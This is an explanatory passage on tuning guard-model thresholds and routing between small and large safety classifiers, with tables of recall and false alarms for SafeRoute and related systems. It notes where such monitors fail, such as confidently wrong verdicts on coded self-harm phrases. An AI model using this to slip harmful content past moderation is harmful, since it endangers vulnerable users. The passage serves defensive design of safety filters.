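Lowering a threshold always risks more false alarms, and each further step adds more than the last. Suppose a million messages include 500 about self-harm. Scores for harmless and self-harm messages each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the self-harm average is three standard deviations higher. The table gives thresholds in standard deviations above the harmless average.

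| Threshold | Self-harm messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 172 | 340 | – |
| 2.5 | 346 | 6,200 | 34 |
| 2.0 | 421 | 22,700 | 220 |
| 1.5 | 467 | 66,800 | 960 |

Each lower threshold takes in a denser part of the harmless curve, while fewer self-harm messages remain to be caught.

Iofinova and colleagues reset the thresholds of pruned image classifiers so that the classifiers predicted each attribute as often as it really occurs. That rule would be a poor choice for rare harms, because here it would allow about 500 flags, which corresponds to the threshold of 3.4 and a recall of only 34%.

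False alarms also add up across categories. If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages under each of 12 categories, and these errors are independent, it blocks 11% of harmless messages. Operators should set a limit on total false alarms first, then lower thresholds only for the categories where missed harms matter most.

### Routing to a larger guard model

An operator can run a small guard model on every message and a large one only on difficult messages. Lee and colleagues built SafeRoute, a router that does this for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. They marked each training text on which the small model was wrong and the large one right, then trained a small network to recognize such texts from the small model's internal values.

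When the large model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the router sent it about 20% of texts. Average F1 over six benchmarks rose from 0.672 to 0.755, about the same as when the large model checked every text. Checks took about half as long as with the large model alone, but 2.3 times as long as with the small model alone. The operator also needs memory for both models, which rules out many phones.

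Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. Average precision rose from 65% to 78%, while recall rose by only one point. Recall improved much more when the large model was IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian.

| Benchmark | Recall, small model alone | With Llama Guard 3-8B | With Granite Guardian 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 69.0% | 68.2% | 87.0% |
| WildGuardMix, replies | 66.3% | 64.5% | 71.0% |
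| ToxicChat | 55.2% | 57.0% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 80.1% | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| XSTest | 83.3% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| HarmBench | 85.7% | 89.7% | 87.3% |

An operator who wants to recover missed harms needs a large model that catches them, and should check that it does so in each category. Lee and colleagues did not report results by harm category.

A simpler router uses the small model's own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues tested one that sends a text to the large model when the small model's score is between about 0.11 and 0.89. It was worse than the trained router at finding texts that only the large model classified correctly, with an average F1 of 0.35 compared with 0.50. It also cannot help when the small model is confidently wrong. For example, if the small model misses 150 of 500 self-harm messages and scores 90 of those below 0.11, even a perfect large model could recover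 only the other 60, which would raise recall from 70% to 82%. Messages with coded phrases that the small model has never learned are likely to be among the 90.

Later systems face the same problem. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which chains classifiers that need little compute with one that needs more, lists confident errors among its failure modes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) recommends a second, larger model for cases that its 0.8-billion-parameter model marks as uncertain. The router in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) chooses among specialist guard models by type of harm and sends apparently harmless texts to none, so no specialist checks a harmful text that the router mistakes for harmless. A trained router can learn to recognize some confident errors, but only if its training data contains similar ones.

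Routing by uncertainty makes more sense when the small model is a quantized copy of the large one, because quantization mostly changes uncertain verdicts. If a guard model behaved like one of the models in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, sending the 16% of texts with the least certain verdicts to the original would reverse most of the changes, but it would not catch harms that the original also misses.
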